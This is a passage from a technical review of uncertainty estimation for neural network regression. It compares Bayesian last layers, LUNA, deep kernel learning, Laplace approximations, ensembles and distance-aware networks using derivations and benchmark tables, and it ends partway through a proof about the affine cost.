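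Choosing the penalty in the usual way, by LPD on test points from the same ranges as the training data, does not detect overconfidence in the gap. A shorter workshop version, *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020), reports an LPD of −2.587 on such points for the model with wide error bars in the gap and −2.581 for the model with narrow ones. Higher LPD is better, so selecting by this score would pick the overconfident model.

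Their remedy, LUNA, changes how the network learns its features. It replaces the single output with M auxiliary heads, each a different linear function of the same features, and maximises

(average log-likelihood of the heads) − λ Σ_{i<j} cos²(∇f_i, ∇f_j) − (weight penalty)

Here ∇f_i is the gradient of head i with respect to the inputs. The squared cosine is 1 when two gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the middle term penalises heads that slope the same way. Every head has to fit the data, but they pass through it at different slopes and tend to separate beyond it. The heads share one set of features, so the features must be able to express all of these functions. LUNA then discards the heads and does Bayesian linear regression on the features as usual. To choose the settings, Thakur and colleagues kept the 10% of models with the best LPD on held-out data, then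 took the one whose heads were most diverse.

LUNA was tested on standard datasets with a band of values of one input removed. The table shows how much larger the model uncertainty was inside this gap than outside it, so a negative number means the model was more confident where it had no data.

| Dataset and input with the gap | Ordinary training | LUNA | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | 24% | 59% | 72% |
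| Concrete, cement | −6% | 56% | 76% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | 5% | 416% | 119% |
| Boston housing, rooms | −7% | −11% | −16% |
| Boston housing, lower-status residents | −6% | 29% | −2% |
| Boston housing, pupil–teacher ratio | −4% | 61% | 18% |

LUNA increased the uncertainty in five of the six gaps, though the results varied a lot between runs (the 416% has a margin of 198 points). But the higher variance did little to improve the LPD. In the superplasticizer gap, LUNA scored −4.28, about the same as ordinary training's −4.29, partly because LUNA's predictions there were worse, with a typical error of 10.1 against 8.5. The Gaussian process scored −3.40.

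The workshop version reported a much larger advantage for LUNA. In the cement gap, LUNA had an LPD of −4.6, compared with −275 for ordinary training. But ordinary training also scored −66 outside the gap, so the baseline was a poor fit even on familiar inputs. In the fuller paper, the two methods scored the same outside the cement gap, and LUNA was only slightly ahead inside it (−3.55 against −3.71).

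The workshop version also found that the size of the network matters. LUNA's model standard deviation rose from 0.42 outside the cement gap to 1.81 inside with two hidden layers, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 with one. LUNA compares the slopes of the heads at the training inputs, so the heads are not guaranteed to disagree in any particular distant region.

### Unused directions and the marginal likelihood

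If a new input's features move in a direction that the training features never used, the variance along that direction depends only on σ_w². The modeller usually sets σ_w² by maximising the marginal likelihood, which unused directions do not affect.

Let m be the number of training examples, t the list of targets, K the number of weights that have the prior variance σ_w², and w̄ the posterior mean of the weights. For fixed features, the negative log marginal likelihood is

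J = (m/2) log(2πσ_e²) + ½ [K log α + log det(ΦᵀΦ + I/α)] + (‖t − Φw̄‖² + ‖w̄‖²/α) / (2σ_e²)

and lower is better. The last term measures how well the model fits the targets without large weights. The square bracket simplifies. K log α is the log determinant of αI, so the bracket equals log det(I + αΦᵀΦ). A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 + αμ_j, where μ_j measures how much the training features cover direction u_j. The part of J that contains the bracket is therefore

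½ Σ_j log(1 + αμ_j)

A direction that no training feature uses has μ_j = 0 and contributes ½ log 1 = 0. It also drops out of the last term, because fitting the training targets doesn't move the weight along that direction away from zero, so w̄ has no component there. J is therefore the same function of α regardless of how many unused directions the network has.

K must count only the weights that have the prior. Fiedler and Lucia exempt the final layer's bias from this prior but still count it in the K that multiplies log α. This adds a ½ log α term that does not come from the data and lowers the fitted α. When the training features cover r directions well, the fitted α is too small by a factor of about r/(r + 1), which makes it half the right size for r = 1 but only 5% too low for r = 20. With the correct count, the sum above still holds up to a constant, provided we subtract each training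 feature's mean before computing the eigenvalues. A direction along which the training features are constant then contributes nothing.

The value of α therefore comes entirely from the directions that the data do use. With one such direction, setting the derivative of J to zero gives

σ_w² = ŵ² − σ_e²/μ

where ŵ is the least-squares weight along that direction and σ_e²/μ is the variance of its estimate. (If the right-hand side is negative, the best σ_w² is zero.) With several well-covered directions, σ_w² is close to the average of their squared weights.

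For example, take σ_e² = 0.01, μ = 50 and ŵ = 0.5. The fitted σ_w² is 0.25, so α is 25. A new input has a feature component of 1 along an unused direction, which gives a model variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true weight along that direction is 3, the prediction is off by 3, or six standard deviations. If the true weight is 0.05, the standard deviation is ten times the error. The training data have the same probability in both cases.

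J is also fairly flat above its best α. In the example with one well-covered direction, multiplying the best α by 10 worsens the total log marginal likelihood by only 0.7, and multiplying it by 100 worsens it by 1.8. Fiedler and Lucia saw the same flatness in their network with two features and three training samples. Raising α above its fitted value barely changed the marginal likelihood or the LPD on the training points, but it greatly improved the LPD on test points, until the predictions became too vague. They therefore tune α on held-out data.

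### Training the features by marginal likelihood

The two-step method learns the features without considering the variance, so it gives no incentive to learn features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data. Ober and Rasmussen therefore tried training the earlier layers by maximising the marginal likelihood too, as if their weights were the settings of a kernel.

They found that the noise variance tended towards zero. An extreme case shows why. Suppose a very flexible network learns a single feature that equals the target at every training input. A weight of 1 then fits the data perfectly, and the determinant sum has only one term. The log marginal likelihood grows without limit, like (m − 1) log(1/σ_e), as σ_e goes to zero. The model variance also goes to zero at every input, because the one weight is known almost exactly.

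Ober and Rasmussen added a weight penalty to control this overfitting, but on datasets with gaps the penalised version had the worst LPD of all their models. A version that also put a prior on the noise variance avoided catastrophic failures, and it did best when they tuned its prior by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search over settings. How well marginal-likelihood training works therefore depends heavily on how it is regularised and tuned.

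Thakur and colleagues also found that marginal-likelihood training gave features that varied little in the gap when the weight penalty was strong, and inconsistent results when it was weak. They offer a proof that, without a penalty, maximising the marginal likelihood makes the features of a ReLU network grow without limit, because larger features allow smaller final-layer weights. The proof counts the benefit of smaller weights but leaves out the determinant. Multiplying every feature by c multiplies each μ_j by c². With α fixed, the determinant terms then grow without limit as c increases, while the weight term can shrink by at most its original size, so the marginal likelihood must eventually fall. Their experimental results do not depend on the proof.

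In J, the posterior mean w̄ is a formula that contains a matrix inverse and the whole training set, so computing gradients through it takes a lot of computation and is prone to numerical errors. Fiedler and Lucia made training easier by treating w̄ as an ordinary set of trainable weights, and they prove that this does not change the best solution. Since w̄ appears only in the last term of J, and the w̄ that minimises that term for any given features is exactly the posterior mean, training reaches the right value without a constraint. The log determinant in J still depends on the features of the whole training set.

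They also argue that the log determinant helps with extrapolation because it pushes the training features into a lower-dimensional subspace. The sum of ½ log(1 + αμ_j) is smaller when the features vary in fewer directions. For example, if α is 100 and the eigenvalues μ_j add up to 10, the sum is 3.5 when all of that total is in one direction and 23 when it is spread equally over ten. Training therefore favours using few directions. A new input whose features leave the subspace is then clearly an extrapolation, and its variance depends directly on α, a relationship they formalise with the affine cost.

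The evidence for a benefit is slight. In a simulation with one input and two outputs, the network trained by marginal likelihood had a test LPD of −18.14 at the fitted α, and a network trained on squared error had −19.20. Both scores are very poor, mostly because of the size of α. The argument also holds only if the features of new inputs leave the subspace. Training by marginal likelihood does not encourage this, since the marginal likelihood depends only on the features of the training inputs. If the network maps distant inputs into the same subspace, near the training features, the variance will be small for any α.

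### The dispute over deep kernel learning

In deep kernel learning, a network maps each input to a few features, and a Gaussian process, usually with a squared-exponential kernel, models the target as a function of those features. Training fits the network's weights and the kernel's settings together by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With a linear kernel, the method is the same as a Bayesian last layer.

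Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the log determinant causes overfitting in these models. With K now standing for the kernel matrix, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ log det(K + σ_e²I) − ½ tᵀ(K + σ_e²I)⁻¹t

The first term penalises complexity and the second measures the fit to the data. Multiplying the kernel and the noise variance by a common factor s increases the complexity penalty by (m/2) log s and divides the data-fit term by s. At the best s, the data-fit term is −m/2 for every kernel, so the marginal likelihoods of two kernels with fitted scales can differ only through the determinant. The determinant is small when the outputs at all the training inputs are highly correlated. Ober and colleagues therefore conclude that a kernel with enough free parameters will correlate all the points, including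 those that have little to do with each other.

The paper's first experiment used 200 points with a single input. The deep kernel's fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly, while a plain squared-exponential kernel fitted the same data smoothly. The learned correlation between outputs was close to 1 across all inputs. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less. Runs that ended with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood, which supports the paper's explanation.

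On five standard regression datasets, deep kernels trained on all the data at once overfitted badly, in most cases worse than an ordinary network. Training on small random batches usually gave better test results, even though it usually reached a lower value of the objective that training maximizes. On building energy data, for example, the objective per example was 3.01 with full batches and 1.21 with small ones, but small batches gave the better test LPD. Ober and colleagues therefore credit the success of deep kernel learning mainly to the randomness of small batches.

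Ober and colleagues also predicted people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces, using a pretrained network whose weights they then trained together with the kernel. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the objective from 1.03 to 1.43 and lowered the test error from 0.38 to 0.34, but the test LPD fell from −4.7 to −10.4 because the uncertainty estimates became worse. These results are averages of only three runs and have wide margins of error. Both models still did far better than the ordinary network, whose LPD was about −49. When Ober and colleagues also sampled the network's weights in the one-input problem, the overfitting disappeared and the error bars widened outside the data.

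Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, agree that training on the full marginal likelihood can make the posterior too narrow. Their method maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood in small batches, and they report that using batches prevented the problem in practice.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who invented deep kernel learning, replied in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (September 2025). They point out that the best scale s depends on the targets and on every other setting of the kernel, because it equals tᵀ(K + σ_e²I)⁻¹t / m, computed before rescaling. Substituting it back gives a complexity penalty that contains (m/2) log s, which measures fit. The trade-off between fit and complexity therefore remains, in a different form.

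Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would apply to any kernel. A very long length-scale in a squared-exponential kernel also correlates all the points and shrinks the determinant, but ordinary Gaussian processes do not normally learn such length-scales because they would fit the targets badly. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise poorly, and they suggest alternatives such as a conditional marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood of some of the training data given the rest. They also say that full-batch training regularly works well, citing earlier applications, but they report no new experiments in the reply.

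The algebra in the reply is correct, and it shows that a constant data-fit term does not by itself imply overcorrelation. Ober and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since they wrote that shrinking the kernel's scale would compromise the fit. But the length-scale example doesn't settle the more important question of whether the trade-off protects a model with thousands of adjustable weights. A single length-scale correlates points according to their distance, whereas a network can adapt the correlations to the targets. In the extreme case, a feature equals the target at every training input, so all the training outputs are perfectly correlated in the prior, the fit is also perfect, and there is no trade-off. Real training stops well short of this, but the extreme case shows that the balance described by Wilson and colleagues can fail in a flexible model, and the experiments show that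 it sometimes does.

Most of the experiments by Ober and colleagues used random test splits, so they are better evidence about overfitting than about extrapolation. Their one-input problem is the most relevant to distant inputs, and it conflicts with Fiedler and Lucia's account. In Fiedler and Lucia's three-sample network, the features of new inputs left the line through the training features, so a larger α could widen the error bars. In Ober and colleagues' deep kernel, the correlation stayed near 1 everywhere, so the training data reduce the variance at almost any input. The same determinant term affected both results, and each is a single small example.

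## Do fuller Bayesian methods, ensembles or distance-aware networks fix the variance?

A Bayesian last layer ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers and can only use the features learned in training. Researchers have tried to fix this by putting a distribution over every weight, comparing several separately trained networks, or constraining the network so that distant inputs keep distant features. Each method widens the error bars in some cases where a Bayesian last layer fails, but none does so for every kind of unfamiliar input.

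### Independent distributions over every weight

Bayes' rule applies to all the weights of a network, but the posterior then has no exact formula because the output is not linear in the earlier weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to maximise

(expected log-likelihood of the training targets under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising this expression also brings q as close as possible to the true posterior. The common mean-field version gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it needs only a mean and a variance per weight.

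Mean-field inference scores well on standard regression benchmarks, which use randomly chosen test points, but it can fail badly between separated clusters of data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) showed this in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* by training a network with 50 tanh units on noisy points from a sine wave, with the inputs in two clusters. The mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as beside the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that samples weights from the posterior itself, gave error bars that widened in the gap for the same network, so the failure came from the mean-field approximation rather than the network.

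A short proof explains part of the failure. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer, its earlier weights are fixed, and its final-layer weights have independent distributions with variances s₁, s₂ and so on. The model variance is then Σ s_i φ_i(x)² plus a constant for the bias, where φ_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i. Each φ_i(x)² is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, so the sum is convex too. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so the variance inside a gap in the data cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its edges.

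For example, suppose the features are max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), with no bias, and all the data lie below −1 or above 1. Changing the three weights in the proportions 1, −2, 1 adds a tent shape that peaks at x = 0 and is zero outside the gap. This doesn't affect the fit to the data, so the exact posterior leaves that combination of weights at its prior variance. If the prior variance σ_w² is 1, the model variance at x = 0 is at least 1/6, a standard deviation of 0.41. An approximate posterior with independent weights, where the first two have variances s₁ and s₂, gives a model variance of s₁ at x = 0 and 4s₁ + s₂ at x = 1. If the variance is 0.01 at x = 1, it can be at most 0.0025 at x = 0.

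The error bars can widen in the gap only if the weights are correlated, so that a change in one offsets a change in another where there are data. Foong and colleagues tested this with ReLU networks on the sine-wave data. The variance was convex when every weight had an independent distribution, a case that the proof does not cover. It rose in the gap when they fixed the earlier weights and did Bayesian linear regression on the last layer, which keeps the correlations between that layer's weights. A Bayesian last layer can therefore give better error bars than a cruder distribution over the whole network. Foong and colleagues trained the features without a weight penalty. Thakur and colleagues found that such a penalty can remove the features' variation in a gap.

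### The linearised Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way and then places a Gaussian over all the weights, centred on the trained values θ̂. The linearised version also treats the output as linear in small changes to the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to every weight. This is a linear regression with g(x) as the features, so the model variance has the same form as before:

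v(x) = g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG/σ_e² + I/σ_w²)⁻¹ g(x)

The rows of G are the gradients at the training inputs, and the mean is still the trained network's output. The gradient with respect to a final-layer weight is the feature that weight multiplies, so a Bayesian last layer is the same method applied only to the final layer's weights. The full version inverts a matrix with one row per weight, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

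Computing the variance from all the network's weights helps with some of the failures of a Bayesian last layer. The yacht model trained only in calm water gives a yacht in waves the same last-layer features as one in calm water. But the gradient of the output with respect to a first-layer weight on wave height is proportional to the wave height. It is zero for every training example and generally not zero for the yacht in waves, so the variance rises.

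Including the earlier weights in the Bayesian treatment does not help when units saturate. For a network that computes w tanh(ux) with u = 1, the gradient with respect to u is w x (1 − tanh²(x)), which is only about 0.00000008w at x = 10. Uncertainty in u therefore adds almost nothing to a gradient-based predictive variance at that input.

### Gap splits

To test the methods on real data, Foong and colleagues introduced gap splits. For each input variable in a dataset, they sorted the examples by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. They also tested the methods on the usual random splits of the same nine datasets.

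Ordinary training did badly on the gap splits of only two datasets, which cover the energy use of buildings and naval propulsion. The table gives the average LPD on these two for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field variational | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
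| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, sampled weights | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, linearised | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

The full-covariance method lets all the weights vary together. Sampled Laplace draws weights from its Gaussian approximation to the posterior and runs the original network with them. Both did well in the naval gap, but their predictions were too uncertain on the random splits. On the sine-wave data, the error bars from sampled Laplace filled the whole plot. Linearising the network adds another approximation but gives better predictions, probably because the Gaussian is the exact posterior for the linearised model and only a poor approximation to the original network's posterior.

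Foong and colleagues conclude that the linearised Laplace approximation is the only method that does well on the random splits and avoids catastrophe on the gap splits. That conclusion is generous for the naval data, where an average of −15.7 means that typical errors were about six predicted standard deviations. This is far better than −260 but still seriously overconfident.

On the other seven datasets, linearised Laplace and mean-field inference scored about the same on average, so the advantage comes from only two datasets. The Laplace experiments used only tanh units, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which makes the error bars jump too. The gap splits test only the region between training points, not beyond them.

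### Exact inference

Better approximations of the posterior help only if the exact posterior has the right variance, and D'Angelo and Henning argue that it need not. They imagine a model that allows just two functions, which differ at every input. For example, if the functions are g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, the data come from g, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then after ten observations the odds in favour of g are typically around 500 million to one, wherever the observations lie. The model variance is then almost zero at every input, even far from the data. This is correct if g is the true function everywhere, but if the true function bends away from g beyond the data, the posterior cannot represent that.

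A neural network's prior determines which functions remain plausible away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning compared the squared-exponential kernel with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, and only the squared-exponential kernel reliably gave high variance away from the data. They computed both posteriors exactly, so approximation error cannot explain the difference.

They also looked for network designs that behave more like the squared-exponential kernel. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of cosine units has almost the same kernel, and its variance rose in the same way away from two clusters of training points. Networks of bump-shaped units behaved similarly near the middle of the input space, but their variance fell towards the edges because the prior variance shrinks there.

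The prior over the weights also affects the predictive variance. In a one-input problem, two common choices of weight variance both fitted the data well but gave very different error bars away from the data. Some methods set the weight prior so that the network approximates a chosen Gaussian process, but only over a region the modeller specifies in advance. The approximation can fail outside that region, so the modeller needs to know beforehand where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

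D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell two handwritten digits apart, treating the labels as −1 and 1. The network was much less certain about one test image of a digit than about one photograph of clothing. They chose these two images because they were the extreme cases, so the comparison shows only that the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, not how often this happens.

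### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input moving away from the data in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region, where the output changes at a constant rate. The standard deviation of the linearised Laplace approximation also grows in proportion to distance there, so the variance grows with the square of the distance.

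A standard deviation that grows linearly may still grow too slowly. In the straight-line model fitted to one point of x², the standard deviation grows linearly with x but the error grows with x². The prediction is therefore wrong by 90 standard deviations at x = 10 and by about 1,000 at x = 100.

Growing uncertainty can also cause trouble of its own in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an expensive function. At each step, a model fitted to the results so far suggests which input to try next. A common rule picks the input with the highest value of

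f(x) + β σ(x)

where f(x) is the predicted mean, σ(x) is the model standard deviation and β sets how strongly the search favours uncertain inputs. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, point out that both terms are linear far from the data, so the rule keeps choosing inputs as far away as possible. Suppose that the mean falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance and the standard deviation rises by 0.3. With β = 2, the score rises by 0.1 per unit, and the search heads outwards even though the model predicts worse results there. Under a squared-exponential Gaussian process, the mean returns to its prior value and the standard deviation levels off, so the score becomes flat instead.

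The problem did not prevent good results when the search had limits. Kristiadi and colleagues tested the linearised Laplace approximation on two standard functions of two inputs and on a search for an image matching a given handwritten digit, starting each search with 20 random inputs. It matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process on all three. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while the neural networks found a close match within a few steps.

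They credit this success mainly to the accuracy of the networks' mean predictions, so it is weak evidence that the variance is reliable. To reduce the outward drift, they recommend bounding the inputs and spreading the initial points at random within those bounds, which makes most of the search interpolation.

### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the variance grow faster. Their concern is classification, where the predicted probability depends on the mean m and the variance v roughly through

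m / √(1 + πv/8)

If m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to distance squared, this ratio approaches a constant and the classifier remains confident. For example, if m = 2d and v = d² at distance d, the probability of the favoured class tends to about 0.96. With two classes, it should tend to 0.5.

The extension places ReLU features along the whole input axis, each switching on at a different point c, and lets their number go to infinity while shrinking the variance of each weight to match. At an input x > 0, a feature that switches on at c contributes in proportion to (x − c)². The total variance is

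κ ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = κx³/3

where κ is a scale that the modeller sets. A mirror-image set of features covers the negative inputs, and with several inputs the method averages the variances over them. The result is a Gaussian process with mean zero, which they add to the trained network. With κ = 1 it adds a variance of 0.0003 at x = 0.1, 0.33 at x = 1 and 333 at x = 10. If the training data lie close to zero after rescaling, the added process hardly changes the predictions there, so it needs no retraining.

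With cubic growth in v, the ratio above falls to zero, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the classifier comes to assign equal probabilities to all its classes far from the data. In regression, the added standard deviation grows as distance to the power 1.5, so the error bars will eventually cover any error that grows in proportion to distance. If the true function is x², the error still grows faster than the error bars. In Bayesian optimisation with no limits on the inputs, the faster growth in variance would push the search outwards more strongly.

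The training data also provide almost no information about κ, because the added features have little effect near the data. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela had the same difficulty with the variance of their added basis function. Since the variance from the extension depends on distance from zero, it adds little in a gap between two clusters on either side of zero. Another version also applies the process to the network's hidden representations, which lets it adapt to the data and improves the uncertainty closer to them.

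### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The method uses the spread of their predictions as the model variance. All the networks fit the training data, so they tend to agree there. The method relies on them disagreeing elsewhere, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

Suppose three ReLU networks have learned x² accurately for inputs between 0 and 1, and continue beyond 1 as straight lines with slopes of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. At x = 10, they predict 17.2, 19 and 20.8. The standard deviation of these predictions is 1.8, but the true value, 100, is 45 standard deviations from their mean. The slopes differ, but all three predictions are far too low because the networks continue in a straight line.

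The networks in an ensemble can also agree because they all revert to a constant. If the features fade to zero far from the data, each network outputs its bias, and if the biases are all close to the average training target, the spread almost disappears. Decision trees have a similar problem because a tree predicts a constant beyond its last split. This helps explain why the tree-based intervals in the yacht benchmark contained none of the true values at high speed. The spread of the tanh ensembles that Kurniawan and colleagues trained also did not grow as fast as the error.

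The weight penalty affects an ensemble's variance, as it does with a Bayesian last layer. In the calm-water example, wave height is always zero in training, so the weights on it get no gradient. Without a penalty, each network keeps its random starting weights on wave height, so the networks' predictions differ when there are waves, and the ensemble's variance rises. A strong penalty shrinks those weights in every network, so waves barely change the predictions or the variance.

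Ensembles do well on ordinary benchmarks. In the regression tests of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, which used random splits, an ensemble had the best LPD of ten methods on Boston house prices (−2.48) and power-plant output (−2.75), but was behind several methods that needed less computing on concrete strength. Ensembles of ten networks were also the strongest method overall in the image classification tests of Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (This is not the Wilson who invented deep kernel learning.) On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ensemble took nearly 48 hours of computing, while adding a distribution over the last layer of an already trained network took 34 seconds.

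### Distance-aware networks

A more direct approach is to stop the network from giving distant inputs the same features. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in 2020, changes both the hidden layers and the output layer.

The hidden layers are residual blocks, which add a learned correction r(x) to their input, so that a block outputs x + r(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, by scaling the matrix down whenever its largest singular value exceeds a set limit. If r can stretch distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, then the distance between the outputs for two inputs x and x′ satisfies

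(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖output(x) − output(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

Two different inputs therefore always have different features. The output layer is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on these features, so the variance rises as the features move away from the training features. To save computation, SNGP approximates the kernel with a large, fixed set of random cosine features, which makes the output layer a Bayesian linear regression. Unlike bump-shaped functions, cosines do not decay with distance, so the prior variance stays roughly constant everywhere.

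In the calm-water example, the residual connection carries wave height forward whatever the weights are, so the variance can respond to it. But the guarantee that distances are preserved weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it by a factor of 58, and layers that reduce the number of dimensions break the lower limit. Preserving distance also makes the model uncertain about changes that don't matter. If every yacht in the training data was white and paint colour was an input, a blue yacht would get wider error bars.

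Wilson and colleagues tested several methods on a small classification problem with three clusters of points on a plane. SNGP gave a variance that was low near the clusters and rose with distance. The linearised network did the same, whether it used all its weights or only the last layer, and neither version required a change to the training. Ensembles and the other methods did not show this pattern consistently.

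The results on photographs are less favourable. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty separated its images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SNGP scored 0.52, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary Bayesian last layer and 0.65 for an ensemble. This may be partly because distances between photographs in pixel space are a poor guide to their content. SNGP's confidence on familiar images was better calibrated than that of the last layer.

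### Does the last layer miss anything?

The linearised Laplace approximation can use every weight, and two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much a Bayesian last layer loses by comparison.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues say that it loses a good deal. Their remedy keeps the computation in the last layer. They calculate the gradients with respect to all the earlier weights at the training inputs, and find the matrix A that best predicts these gradients from the last-layer features by least squares. They then replace the earlier gradients with Aφ(x). With σ_w² = 1, the model variance becomes

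v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/σ_e² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹ φ(x)

An ordinary Bayesian last layer has I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. Replacing I with (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ is equivalent to widening the prior over the last-layer weights by different amounts in different directions. They prove that the new variance is therefore never smaller than that of an ordinary last layer with the same σ_w² and σ_e².

This enriched last layer still computes the variance from the last-layer features alone, so it gives two inputs with the same features the same variance and cannot detect the yacht in waves. The gradients with respect to the wave-height weights are zero at every training input, so A predicts zero for them everywhere, whereas the full linearised network keeps these gradients.

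Wilson and colleagues compared the last layer with the fully linearised network and found no meaningful difference. The table shows the LPD on the four regression datasets that both papers used. The papers measured the targets on different scales, so the scores can be compared only within each paper.

| Method | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, last layer | −3.39 | −0.92 | −2.82 | −1.03 |
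| Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, enriched last layer | −3.10 | −0.75 | −2.78 | −1.00 |
| Wilson and colleagues, last layer | 0.56 | 2.56 | 0.90 | −0.31 |
| Wilson and colleagues, whole network | 0.32 | 2.40 | 0.89 | −0.28 |

The enriched version beat the ordinary last layer on every dataset. But the last layer did at least as well as the whole network on three of these four, and on seven of the nine datasets that Wilson and colleagues tried, though many of the differences were within the margins of error. The results were similar when they used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model's uncertainty separated its correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.84 for the whole network and 0.82 for the last layer, a difference well within the margins of error. Using the whole network took ten times as long and more than three times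 the memory.

The papers probably disagree partly because they set the scale of the variance differently. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tuned the noise variance but left σ_w² at 1. If that value is too small for the last layer, any method that widens the prior will look better. Wilson and colleagues used validation data to rescale each method's variance separately and bring its coverage close to the stated levels, which removes any constant factor by which the last layer underestimates the variance. In their one-input example, based on the curve x³, they set the scale by hand and gave the last layer a prior variance ten times as large as the whole network's, and both methods' error bars covered the true curve.

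Results for the variational Bayesian last layer of Harrison and colleagues, which also treats only the last layer as uncertain, support this explanation. This method learns its features and its last-layer distribution together. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested it on a task where a program must explore to find rare high rewards, and measured the reward lost by poor choices on a scale where choosing at random scores 100. At the hardest setting, the ordinary last layer lost 55.8, the variational one 24.4 and the enriched one 21.8. When they trained models on red wines and used the variance to pick out white wines, the AUROC scores were 0.88, 0.95 and 0.96, in the same order. A method can therefore achieve most of the gain without treating the earlier weights as uncertain.

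A constant multiplier also can't fully explain the wine result, since multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged. Raising α changes the AUROC because it increases the variance mainly along directions that the training features cover poorly.

Wilson and colleagues also compare the marginal likelihoods of the two models theoretically, for very wide networks with random weights. The last layer does worse only when there are far more training examples than units in a layer, and in their experiments this disadvantage disappeared after training. But the theory assumes that the targets are noise unrelated to the inputs. The marginal likelihood also depends only on the training data, so two models with equal marginal likelihoods can have very different variances at distant inputs.

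Most of the regression scores in both papers come from random splits, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. A fairer test would train both methods on data in which some input never varies, tune each one's scale in the same way, and then vary that input. The whole network's gradients would respond to the change, but the last layer's might not.

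## How can distance from the training data be measured?

A measure of distance from the training data can indicate that a prediction is an extrapolation before anyone knows the true value. One candidate is the distance from a new input's features to the convex hull of the training features, which is the set of their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Fiedler and Lucia reject this measure because it requires too much computation. Finding the nearest point of the hull means choosing a weight for every training example. Because the weights can't be negative, no simple formula gives them, so a computer has to search for them again for each new input, and the search takes longer with more examples and more features.

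Fiedler and Lucia propose the affine cost, a measure that requires less computation, and show that it equals the model variance of a Bayesian last layer divided by the noise variance.

### The affine cost

The affine cost measures how hard it is to rebuild a new input's features from the training features. Let φ_i be the features of training example i. The rebuilding uses a weight ν_i for each example, and a residual e for whatever the weighted sum misses:

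minimise ‖ν‖² + γ‖e‖²

subject to Σ ν_i φ_i + e = φ(x) and Σ ν_i = 1

‖ν‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and γ sets how heavily the residual is penalized. Because the weights may be negative, they can produce any point on the affine hull without a residual. The affine hull is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the training features. A point far out along it needs large weights of opposite signs, which makes the first term large, while a point off it needs a residual.

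With γ = α, the affine cost equals v(x)/σ_e². The proof has four steps.

1. Add an entry that always equals 1 to every list of features, including φ(x) and the rows of Φ. The final layer's weight on this entry is its bias. The two constraints then become one, Φᵀν + Me = φ(x), where M is the identity matrix with a row of zeros added at the bottom. The zeros keep the residual out of the constant entry, so the weights must still sum to one.
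2. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum has ν = Φλ and e = Mᵀλ/γ for some vector λ.
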